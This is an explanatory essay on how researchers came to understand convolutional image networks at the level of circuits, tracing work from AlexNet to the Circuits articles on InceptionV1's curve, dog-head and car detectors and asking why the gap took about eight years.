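# How long it took to understand convolutional networks at the level of circuits, and what set the pace

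## Convolutional networks and the years from AlexNet to Circuits

A convolutional network is a neural network for images that applies the same small grids of learned numbers at every position of its input. Engineers used such networks from about 1990 to read handwritten digits. They became the standard way to recognise objects in photographs only after October 2012, when three researchers in Toronto won an annual contest by a wide margin with a network now called AlexNet. Training produced the steps by which AlexNet distinguishes a leopard from a cherry, in the form of about 60 million numbers. Nobody designed those steps, and researchers could run, copy and improve on the network without knowing what they were.

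In March 2020, roughly eight years after AlexNet, a team at OpenAI began publishing the Circuits articles, which explain how parts of a similar network work. To work this out, the team examined the numbers that connect one layer to the next. Few researchers have asked directly why the gap was that long, so most of the evidence is what researchers wrote at the time about their tools, aims and doubts.

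### How a convolutional layer works

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights and adds up the products. Its output for a given image is called its activation. A neuron excites one in the next layer if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the network on labelled photographs and adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct label more likely.

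In a convolutional layer, each neuron covers only a small patch of the image at a time and uses the same weights on every patch. For example, a neuron might have a 3x3 grid of weights in which every row is −1, 0, 1. The image might be 7x7 pixels and show a bright vertical stripe on a dark background, so that every row of pixels is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The grid starts over the top left corner, where each weight is multiplied by the pixel beneath it and the results are added. Each row of the grid contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows give 3. The grid then moves one pixel to the right and the calculation is repeated. Five positions fit across the image, and their sums are 3, 3, 0, −3, −3.

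The last step applies a function called ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. The activation is high around the left edge of the stripe, where dark turns to bright, and zero at the right edge, where bright turns to dark. So this neuron detects one kind of vertical edge. The grid also fits in five positions from top to bottom, so the complete output is a 5x5 map of activations. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture: a grid K pixels wide on an image W pixels wide yields a map W − K + 1 wide.

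A real layer contains many such neurons. In one example from the lecture, six neurons with 5x5 grids turn a 32x32 colour image into six 28x28 maps. Ten neurons in the next layer take all six maps as input, so each has six grids of weights, one for each map.

A first-layer weight applies to a pixel, so anyone can print the grid of weights as a small picture and see an edge in it. A weight in a later layer applies to the output of another neuron. A reader can see from it that neuron 37, say, counts strongly in the lower left of the patch, but this is useless until somebody has found out what neuron 37 detects. Chris Olah, who led the Circuits work, made this point in the slides of a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. He asked why people so often inspect the weights of the first layer and not the others, and answered that only in the first layer does the context come without extra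 work.

### What AlexNet did, and what nobody knew about it

The contest used ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that people had labelled. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Under the contest rules (ImageNet, 2012), a program could give up to five categories for each test photograph, and the result counted as an error if the correct one was not among them. The organisers released the full results on 13 October 2012, a day after a workshop in Florence.

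*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the second-best team. The winning figure slightly overstates how well a single network did, because it comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger set of ImageNet pictures. A single network had an error rate of about 18%, which would still have won easily. The organisers' account of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), lists 16.4% for the entry without the extra data and identifies the runner-up as a team from the University of Tokyo.

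AlexNet has eight layers, five of them convolutional, and it took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. The idea was old. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* compares it with a document-reading network that Yann LeCun described in 1998, which had seven layers and 60,000 weights and other learned numbers. AlexNet had a thousand times as many. (Krizhevsky and his co-authors put the number of neurons at 650,000, but they counted each detector again at every position in the image. Counting each detector once, the five convolutional layers contain 1,376.)

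The Tokyo team had averaged several classifiers that used hand-designed numerical summaries of image patches. Krizhevsky and his colleagues fed in raw pixel colours and let training determine how to process them. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls the result an earthquake for interpretability, the field that tries to make learned programs understandable to people. Engineers now had good reason to adopt models with many layers of internal variables that nobody had designed to be understood.

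The AlexNet paper shows how far understanding went in 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed the 96 grids of weights in the first layer, which showed stripes of various widths and directions and some coloured blobs. They also found that removing any one of the middle layers made the network's first guess wrong about 2% more often. This showed that those layers were useful, but not what they did.

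A year later, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that there was still little insight into how these models worked inside. They called this "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint and warned that without such insight, the search for better models came down to trial and error. They also noted that researchers who visualized features mostly stopped at the first layer. Two years after that, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), working at Google, wrote in *Inceptionism* that they still understood surprisingly little about why some models work and others do not.

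Reading weights was not new either. Bau recounts that the researchers who popularised the standard training method in 1986 examined the weights of a very small network that had learned to tell symmetric rows of pixels from asymmetric ones, and found a correct and comprehensible procedure in them. By 2012, nobody had repeated this in a network big enough to recognise photographs.

### What counts as understanding a circuit

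*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first of the Circuits articles, uses "feature" for a property of the input that a neuron or combination of neurons tracks, such as a curve or a wheel, and "circuit" for a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Someone understands part of a network at the level of circuits when they know its features and how the weights build later features from earlier ones, well enough to predict the effect of editing those weights. The prediction makes the claim testable, because an edit that has a different effect shows that the explanation was wrong.

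Two other kinds of knowledge can look similar, and researchers had both of them earlier.

One kind of knowledge is knowing which pixels mattered. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the probability of the correct label changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply. A saliency map, a picture of the pixels that most affect the output for one image, gives the same kind of information. Either method can show that the network used the dog's face in this photograph, but not what it computed from the face.

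The other is knowledge of what a single neuron responds to. Researchers can collect the photographs that activate it most, or use optimisation to generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible, a technique called feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and colleagues, applied this to a network called InceptionV1 or GoogLeNet, and Google's post announcing the article said the technique could show what every neuron in that network detects. This is much more informative than a map of pixels. But a neuron that responds to cars might do so because it combines wheels with windows, or because it responds to shiny paint, and an image that strongly activates it may not show which. Four months later, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released Lucid, a software library for making such images, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Google's research post of the same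 title acknowledged that the 2017 work had not explained how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

A circuit-level account of the car neuron would be that it has positive weights from a wheel detector in the lower part of its grid and from a window detector in the upper part. Deleting the wheel weights should then make it respond less to cars whose wheels are in view. Olah compares the task to reading a computer program with the variable names removed. The reader has to work out what each variable stands for before the instructions make sense, and then still has to work out what the instructions do.

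### Which dates to count from

The Circuits researchers did most of their work on InceptionV1. ImageNet's results for the 2014 contest list it as an entry from Google, and *Going Deeper With Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes it as 22 layers deep. Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits articles, gives its size as about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to study one at a time. The longest study of a single circuit is *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), which explains how the network detects curves and describes an imitation the researchers then built by hand.

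| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest |
| November 2013 | Zeiler and Fergus publish pictures of what excites neurons in the middle layers of a network modelled on AlexNet |
| 2014 | Google enters InceptionV1 in the ImageNet contest |
| June 2015 | Mordvintsev and colleagues publish simple techniques for looking inside image classifiers |
| November 2017 | *Feature Visualization* appears, with images for the neurons of InceptionV1 |
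| March 2018 | Olah and Satyanarayan release the Lucid software |
| During 2018 | Olah makes the first attempts to explain neurons of InceptionV1 by their weights |
| 2019 | Olah presents the ideas behind Circuits in a keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualisation and AI |
| 10 March 2020 | Olah and colleagues publish *Zoom In*, the first Circuits article |
| 30 January 2021 | Cammarata and colleagues publish *Curve Circuits* |

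*Zoom In* appeared about seven and a half years after AlexNet, and *Curve Circuits* a little over eight years after it. The publication of *Zoom In* is the better date for the discovery, because by then Olah and colleagues had described the curve circuit in outline and set weights by hand to imitate it. Outsiders could not examine the case in detail until *Curve Circuits* appeared.

The start date makes more difference. Counting from the appearance of InceptionV1 in 2014, instead of from 2012, shortens the interval to *Zoom In* to about five and a half years. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and founded it with Olah and others, also starts in 2014. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) dates the early era of this research from 2014 to 2020. One argument for keeping 2012 is that Olah and colleagues report finding curve detectors in AlexNet too, though they call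 the evidence anecdotal. If they are right, researchers who wanted to trace a curve circuit did not have to wait for InceptionV1.

The count is much shorter if it starts in 2018, when, by the group's own account, Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights. *Zoom In* came out about two years later. On that count, the work went fairly quickly once somebody tried it, and most of the eight years had passed before anyone in the group did. An explanation of the pace therefore has to account mainly for the years from 2012 to 2018.

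Li and colleagues date the dominance of convolutional networks in computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, after which transformers, a different kind of network, took over. Researchers found the first readable circuits just as the field was making this change.

### The candidate explanations

Researchers may have lacked the right methods. The weights of a middle layer cannot be interpreted until someone knows what its neurons detect, and good tools for finding that out came late. Doubt may also have slowed the work. Olah and colleagues describe a research community divided over whether single neurons track anything meaningful, and a researcher who thinks they do not has little reason to study them one by one. The field may also have had other goals, since Olah remarked that interpretability research generally does not aim to reverse engineer networks. Careers may have been a factor too, as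 few people worked on the problem and Distill acknowledged that a single circuit was a small and unusual topic for a machine learning paper. Progress also depended on computing power and software, without which nobody could have produced images and weight diagrams for thousands of neurons. A sceptic could argue that 2020 should not count as the year of understanding, because the Circuits articles explained too little of one network.

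Most of these remarks describe the state of a field and were not meant to explain a delay. Even if many researchers doubted single neurons, it would take separate evidence to show that their doubt delayed the field by several years.

Much of the testimony also comes from one group. Olah is an author of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 publications in the table and of both Circuits articles, and all six authors of *Zoom In* worked at OpenAI when it appeared. Amodei worked there too, and warns in his 2025 essay that his time at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has coloured his account. These people know best when the work began and what held it up. But they also had a stake in the view that earlier research had looked in the wrong place, and their agreement with one another is not independent confirmation. Zeiler, Fergus and Bau wrote from outside the group, so their complaints about how little anyone understood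 carry more weight than another statement from within it.

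## What the Circuits work established about InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks in general. The first is that features are the basic units of a network, which people can study and understand. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks. They described all three as speculative and compared them to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

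The three claims had unequal support. The team had examined thousands of neurons in InceptionV1 for the first, worked out a small number of circuits in detail for the second, and noticed some of the same features in other networks for the third. The second claim was also the newest. Other researchers had already proposed versions of the first and third, but Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Visualizing Weights* that, as far as they knew, nobody before the Circuits project had mapped weights between hidden layers (those between the input and the output) to meaningful algorithms. So the circuits, more than the features, took until 2020 to understand.

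Olah and his co-authors define a feature as a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons in the same layer, such as 0.8 times neuron A plus 0.6 times neuron B. They mostly worked with the simplest case, a single neuron.

### The first five layers

The team started with the first five layers, which they call early vision. These contain 1,056 neurons, about a tenth of the network. Circuits there are only a few layers deep, so a researcher can trace them back to the pixels. The team sorted the neurons into families that seemed to detect variants of the same thing, judging by the images that activated each neuron and its connections to the layers before and after.

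| Layer | What many of its neurons detect |
|---|---|
| First (conv2d0) | Edges at a particular angle, contrasts between two colours |
| Second (conv2d1) | Edges at a particular angle, whichever side is dark |
| Third (conv2d2) | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| Fourth (mixed3a, or 3a) | Early curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| Fifth (mixed3b, or 3b) | Curves, spirals, boundaries of objects, fur, eyes, very small heads |

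The step from the first layer to the second is the easiest to follow. The neuron described earlier, whose grid has rows of −1, 0, 1, responds to the left edge of a bright stripe but not to the right edge. A neuron with rows of 1, 0, −1 does the opposite. A second-layer neuron with positive weights from both responds to a vertical edge whichever side is dark. The first layer of InceptionV1 contains many of these opposite pairs, and the second layer combines them this way.

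Some neurons compute something closer to logic. One in layer 3a detects the absence of colour. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour in its patch tends to switch it off.

A few neurons in the catalogue became the subject of whole articles, while many others got a few minutes of attention. The team suspected that some of the families were real groupings and others were merely convenient. Layer 3b in particular has many neurons that fit no simple description, such as ones that respond to parts of certain animals but also to many other things.

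### How ten neurons detect curves

The best-understood family is the curve detectors, a group of ten neurons in layer 3b. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. Training rewarded the network only for correct labels, such as breeds of dog, and the curve detectors formed as a by-product.

The value of such a neuron before the ReLU step is its pre-activation. At position p in the image, it is

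z(p) = b + Σ w(i, d) × a(i, p + d)

Here a(i, p + d) is the activation of neuron i in the previous layer, at the position shifted by d from p, and w(i, d) is the weight for that neuron and shift. The sum runs over all neurons in the previous layer and all 25 shifts in a 5x5 grid. The constant b, which training also sets, acts as a threshold when it is negative. The neuron's activation is then ReLU(z(p)).

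The most important inputs to the ten curve detectors are line detectors and smaller, cruder curve detectors in layer 3a. The 25 weights from any one earlier neuron to a later one form a grid that a researcher can print. Olah and colleagues looked at the grids that connect the early curve detectors to the later ones. When two detectors have similar orientations, the grid has strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. When they have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. So the later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve running in the right direction at each point along an arc.

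An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a neuron detects arches, and its weights from an early arch detector are

```
0  0  0  0  0
0  2  2  2  0
2  0  0  0  2
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
```

Let b be −10. If the image contains an arch in the right place, the early detector might have an activation of 3 in each of the five cells on the arc. These cells contribute 5 × 2 × 3 = 30, so the pre-activation is 20 and the neuron fires. A short fragment that activates the early detector in only one cell contributes 6, so the pre-activation is −4 and the neuron doesn't fire. If the image instead contains a bowl shape that crosses the arc in two cells, the early bowl detector has an activation of 3 in both. Its weights there are −2, so the pre-activation is −12 − 10 = −22 and the output is zero.

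The real early detectors, in layer 3a, also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way. The detectors in 3b do not, and these negative weights would explain how the flaw is corrected. A curve facing the wrong way activates the opposite early detector strongly and the matching one only weakly, so the inhibition outweighs the excitation.

The weights also have a rotational symmetry. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compares four curve detectors that are 90 degrees apart, chosen for their clean weights. From one detector to the next, the pattern of excitation and inhibition rotates along with the preferred curve. The line and edge detectors that feed into the curve detectors also come in rotated copies. Understanding the circuit for one orientation is therefore enough to understand the others, which cuts the amount to explain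 by a factor of about 50.

### A shortcut in reading the weights

The 5x5 grids that the team printed are not stored in the network in that form. Large grids are expensive to compute when a layer has many inputs, so InceptionV1 first reduces the output of layer 3a to a small number of intermediate neurons. Each of these takes a weighted sum of the 3a neurons at a single position, which is a 1x1 convolution, and applies ReLU. The 5x5 grids then apply to the intermediate neurons. The full calculation is

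z(p) = b + Σ v(k, d) × ReLU(c(k) + Σ u(k, i) × a(i, p + d))

where u holds the 1x1 weights, v the 5x5 weights and c the thresholds of the intermediate neurons k. The intermediate neurons are hard to interpret, because each one mixes many signals. The team skipped over them by multiplying the two sets of weights together:

w(i, d) = Σ v(k, d) × u(k, i), summed over k

Multiplying the weights together gives one grid for each pair of neurons in 3a and 3b, but it ignores the ReLU in the middle. Suppose an intermediate neuron has a weight of 1 from neuron A, a weight of −1 from neuron B, a threshold of zero, and an output weight of 2. The multiplied weights are then 2 for A and −2 for B. If A alone is active at 3, these weights correctly predict a contribution of 6. If B alone is active at 3, they predict −6, but the true contribution is zero because the ReLU turns the intermediate value of −3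 into zero. B can cancel the effect of A, but it cannot push the contribution below zero.

The error can be large when researchers multiply weights across several layers. Voss and colleagues describe a neuron that detects the boundaries of objects. One sign of a boundary is a change from fine texture to smooth areas, and the neuron responds whichever side the texture is on. A detector of fine texture two layers back strongly excites the neuron through one route and strongly inhibits it through another. These effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the texture detector seems to have almost no influence.

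Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their grids leave out one ReLU. This omission matters less for the curve detectors because the team also ran many experiments on the complete network.

### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

Olah and his co-authors give seven arguments, four about how the neurons behave and three about the weights. They note that researchers could use the same arguments for other features.

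The first uses feature visualization, which optimises images to activate the neurons. These images always show curves, even when the program also rewards variety among them. This is evidence that curves cause the neurons to activate, since the optimisation changes a pixel only if the change makes the neuron respond more.

The second argument relies on photographs from ImageNet, for which the team studied neuron 379 most closely. Its average pre-activation is about −200, and it fires in 11% of cases, though strong activations are much rarer. The photographs that produce strong activations show clear curves in the expected orientation, while weak activations tend to come from curves that are too flat or slightly turned. The most negative pre-activations come from curves that face the other way, as the weights would suggest.

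Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 379 show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To rule this out, the team multiplied each input neuron's activation by its weight, which shows how much each part of the photograph contributed. The contributions came from the clock's curved rim.

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, also sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The groups matched different levels of activation well. But if a neuron fires weakly on a great many images, most of its output could still come from something other than curves. So the team weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, to estimate its share of the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55%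 of that average.

This is the weakest of the numbers. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and they had some evidence for this. When they traced the contributions in images that Cammarata had labelled as having no curve, they found faint curves in many of them. But that check relies partly on the interpretation of the weights that it is meant to support. If the labels are taken at face value, nearly half of the neuron's output comes from images without a proper curve.

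For the third argument, the team drew the curves, so they could vary one property at a time and did not depend on anyone's labels. Some simple drawings pushed the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses than curves, and the response grew as the team rounded off the corner. The drawings also revealed a defect, since barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

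For the fourth, the team took photographs that activated one curve detector and rotated them. That neuron's response weakened and the next one in the family began to respond, so the ten neurons seem to detect rotated versions of the same thing. They cover the circle unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later found detectors for several of the missing orientations in combinations of neurons. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, concluded that all the curve neurons read from a single continuous range of curves.

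The fifth argument is the arrangement of weights described above, which explains why a curve should activate these neurons. The team saw no sign in the weights that anything else would, though they did not know what many of the smaller weights do. The sixth argument is that the next layer uses the curve detectors as expected, to build detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. A circle detector, for example, has positive weights from curve detectors placed around a ring.

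The last argument is that the team could build an artificial version of the curve circuit from its understanding of the algorithm. Olah explained in the 2020 slides that a small Python program set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying the trained weights. The layers detect edges first, then lines and early curves, then full curves, and have around 50,000 parameters in total. *Curve Circuits* compares the artificial neurons with the trained ones on drawn curves and reports that they respond approximately alike across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial version copes less well with varied colours and textures, which the trained network handles through extra neurons in the early layers.

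Of the seven lines of evidence, the imitation is the hardest to explain away, because a vague or mistaken account of the weights would be unlikely to produce a working curve detector. The imitation proves that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, and the trained weights show the same pattern. It doesn't show that the trained neurons detect only curves, and Olah and colleagues accept that the neurons might also respond, rarely or weakly, to some other kind of image.

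### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

Curves are a modest test, since edge detectors were already familiar and a curve is not much more complicated than an edge. Sceptics had stronger doubts about neurons that detect things like heads. ImageNet has about a hundred categories of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons that respond to parts of dogs.

The photographs that activate neuron 409 in layer 4b show dog heads, but Olah pointed out that the neuron might be responding only to snouts, or to a kind of fur found on heads. Feature visualization produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which counts against both alternatives.

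The circuit around such neurons spans four layers. Two parallel pathways run through three of them, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway has negative weights to the other. Both then excite the same neurons, which respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The team calls this pattern "unioning over cases".

To see the effect of the mutual inhibition in a simplified version, let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let all weights be 1 or −1. The two pathways then output ReLU(L − R) and ReLU(R − L), and the final neuron adds them. If L is 5 and R is 1, the result is 4 + 0 = 4. If both are 5, the result is 0. The final neuron therefore responds much more when the evidence clearly favors one direction than when it is mixed.

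The positions of the weights also fit this account. Some neurons detect a head joined to a neck, and their weights from head detectors are positive only on the side where the head should be. Where the pathways merge, the areas of positive weight extend in different directions for the two orientations, so the snout ends up at the same point. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this, because a neuron that responded to eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement would have been much simpler. They add that some detectors of dog parts also bypass the two pathways and connect directly to the later head neurons.

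Olah reported that when the team tested the explanation by removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The team could use the circuit to predict where errors would occur, whereas Krizhevsky and colleagues had no way to predict which photographs AlexNet would misclassify when they removed whole layers.

Still, the evidence for the dog-head circuit is weaker than the evidence for curves. Nobody rebuilt the circuit by hand, and removing an entire neuron is a cruder test than changing particular weights. *Zoom In* mentions plans for a later article that would test the team's theory by editing the weights.

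### Cars among the dogs

The third circuit in *Zoom In* shows both a success of the method and a difficulty with it. The car neuron described earlier, which combines wheels with the windows above them, is in layer 4c. Voss and colleagues confirmed that arrangement by generating an image for each position in the grid from all the weights at that position combined, and the images showed windows above wheels.

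The car neuron connects strongly to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, rather than to another car detector. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Another polysemantic neuron, in layer 4e, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so the neuron does not seem to detect something that cats and cars have in common.

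Olah and colleagues use the term "superposition" for the spreading of a feature over several neurons. They think it allows a network to store more features than it has neurons. In an invented example, neuron A responds to spaniels and neuron B to terriers, and both also respond to cars. All activations are 0 or 1. In the next layer, a neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) outputs 1 for a car and 0 for either dog. Another that computes ReLU(A − B) outputs 1 for a spaniel and 0 for a car or a terrier. The two original neurons therefore store three features, which later neurons can separate. The scheme fails on a photograph of a spaniel next to a terrier, because A and B are then both 1, just as they are for a car, so it works best for things that rarely appear together.

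A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another and so never interfere. If a little interference is acceptable, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with n.

In the car circuit, the network had already separated cars from dogs in layer 4c, so the mixing in the next layer cannot come from an inability to tell them apart. This mixing makes the weights much harder to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher cannot consider separately. Gorton calls polysemantic neurons a roadblock for the original project.

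This weakens the first claim but does not refute it. A car feature still exists in the later layer as a combination of neurons, which is why the team defined features as directions. But in 2020 they had no general way to find the right combinations, and could only hope that somebody would learn to "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each.

### The same features in other networks

*Zoom In* acknowledged that its evidence for universality was anecdotal. It reported curve detectors in VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as AlexNet, and a few low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

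Earlier researchers had found that neurons in different networks often have strongly correlated activations. Olah and colleagues did not think this proved that the networks learn the same features, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would also be correlated. A proper test would be to identify the features in several networks and then check whether similar weights connect them.

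The series came closest to such a test ten months later, with *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021). It covers fifteen neurons in layer 3a of InceptionV1 that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, a contrast that often occurs where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. *Zoom In* had briefly described such neurons, which nobody on the team had expected. To simplify the weights, the researchers looked for a few groups of input neurons that could account for most of the weights. They found two, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas. Each detector has positive weights from one group on one side of its grid and from the other group on the opposite side.

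The researchers then found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They also found the same two groups when they applied the same analysis to the weights in AlexNet, a ResNet and InceptionV3. This is evidence that a circuit, and not just a feature, recurs across networks, but it covers only one small circuit near the input, in networks trained to classify photographs.

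In the article on symmetry, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which they forced half the neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly, since they had made no effort to tune it, but it still learned counterparts of the curve, boundary and fur detectors in InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studied a vision transformer, a network with a very different design, and traced a circuit in which line detectors combine into curve detectors much as they do in InceptionV1.

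Olah noted in 2020, however, that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to learn features that people could recognise. One of the open questions on the slides was why some networks form such features and others do not.

### How much of the network the team understood

In the same slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. If the 80% refers to neurons, the team understood around 850 of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers and around 2,150 of the roughly 9,000 in the later layers, or about a quarter.

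These are counts of neurons, and the team had explained far fewer circuits. Even in those, they concentrated on the largest weights. Each neuron also has too many small weights to inspect, and Voss and colleagues did not know how much of the computation depends on them. They thought a good deal of it could, because a feature in superposition may consist of small contributions to many neurons.

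## The view that methods set the pace

The team could explain the car neuron because they already knew that one of its inputs detects wheels and another detects windows. Without that knowledge, the weights would have been two grids of meaningless numbers. On one view, this accounts for most of the eight years. Researchers couldn't interpret hidden weights until they had identified the neurons at both ends, and the tools for doing that became good enough only around 2017.

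*Visualizing Weights*, by Voss and colleagues, comes closest to stating this view. It names three barriers to making sense of weights and adds that these may have contributed to researchers' habit of not inspecting the weights. Olah and Satyanarayan had similarly written in 2018 that much recent work concerned the input and output layers, arguably because those layers have a clear meaning. Both remarks are about why researchers looked elsewhere, and it is a further inference that better tools would have led researchers to understand circuits sooner.

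### Why the neurons had to come first

In his 2020 slides, Olah divided the job into correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. He described neither step as easy. Only first-layer weights are exempt from this difficulty, because they are "contextualized automatically".

Mistakes in identifying neurons also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher identifies each neuron correctly half the time and the mistakes are independent. The chance of getting all the neurons right in a circuit of six is 0.5⁶, or less than 2%. At 90% accuracy, it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A tool could therefore be good enough for interesting remarks about single neurons and still be useless for circuits.

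The first of the three barriers, which Voss and colleagues call contextualization, was that the neurons had no names. They dealt with it by labeling the grid of weights with images of what each neuron responds to.

Another barrier was that neurons can affect each other indirectly, through layers in between. The team handled this with the multiplied weights described earlier, which they computed as gradients after replacing each non-linear operation with the closest linear one. Any software that can train a network can compute gradients, so this required no new invention. The barrier was also lower in AlexNet, which has no layers of compressed intermediate neurons like those in InceptionV1.

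The last barrier was the number of weights. A curve detector in layer 3b has 256 possible inputs from layer 3a and 25 weights for each, which makes 6,400. Voss and colleagues concentrated on the largest weights. They also used a standard technique, non-negative matrix factorization, to reduce the inputs to a few groups, as the team did for the high-low frequency detectors. With three groups, they could colour one red, one green and one blue, and fit all of a neuron's weights into one small picture. This works even if nobody knows what the inputs detect. They found, for example, that weights near the end of InceptionV1 form horizontal bands. But such a picture shows only that the weights have spatial structure, and a researcher still has to name the neurons to work out what the weights compute. The case that methods set the pace therefore depends mostly on how long that naming took.

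### Running the network backwards

In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus published a way to show what activates a neuron in any layer. Their method, called a deconvolutional network, starts with a photograph that activates the neuron and works backwards to the pixels responsible.

The main obstacle is pooling, an operation that follows some of AlexNet's convolutional layers. Pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block of a map. If a block contains 1, 5, 0 and 2, the output is 5, and the next layer gets no information about where in the block the 5 was. Zeiler and Fergus recorded the position of each maximum in what they called a switch. The full procedure is:

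1. Run the photograph through the network and record the switches.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back where its switch indicates, with zeros in the rest of the block.
4. Apply ReLU, because activations in the original network are never negative.
5. Apply the layer's own grids of weights in reverse, flipped vertically and horizontally, to get values for the layer below.
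6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the values are pixels.

The result resembles a small piece of the photograph in which the parts that contributed most stand out. Zeiler and Fergus produced one for each of the nine photographs that activated a neuron most. For one neuron in the fifth layer, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the neuron was responding to grass in the background. Other neurons responded to corners in the second layer, to mesh patterns and text in the third, and to dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth.

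Zeiler and Fergus also checked a few of the pictures with their grey-square test. The neuron's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the reconstruction. The pictures also exposed flaws in AlexNet's first two layers. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer grids from 11x11 to 7x7 and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four, which made the network more accurate.

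The method has an important limit as a way to name neurons, because it can only show what is in the photographs, and the switches carry over some of the photographs' layout. The calculation uses all the weights between the neuron and the pixels, but a reader can't tell from the resulting picture how the neuron combines its inputs.

### Optimising an image

Activation maximisation starts with random pixels instead of photographs and changes the pixels step by step to increase the activation of a chosen neuron. It keeps the network's weights fixed and uses the gradient ∂a/∂x, which measures how much the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The same calculation that adjusts the weights during training gives this gradient.

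Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the general form of the problem. The aim is to find the image x that maximises

a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation and R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty for images that don't look natural. Each step changes the image as follows:

x ← x + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

The constants ε₁ and ε₂ set the step size. Researchers can also leave out the penalty and instead correct the image directly after each step, for example by blurring it slightly.

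Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They fixed the overall size of the pixel values instead of subtracting a penalty. Their networks were not convolutional and had learned from 28x28 images of handwritten digits or 12x12 patches of natural images. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer neurons produced shapes like digits, and others produced corners.

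Erhan and colleagues also found that the method stopped working on patches of 20x20 pixels, where the search no longer settled on a single answer. They suspected that it had worked before only because the images were so simple, but thought convolutional networks might make it work on larger images.

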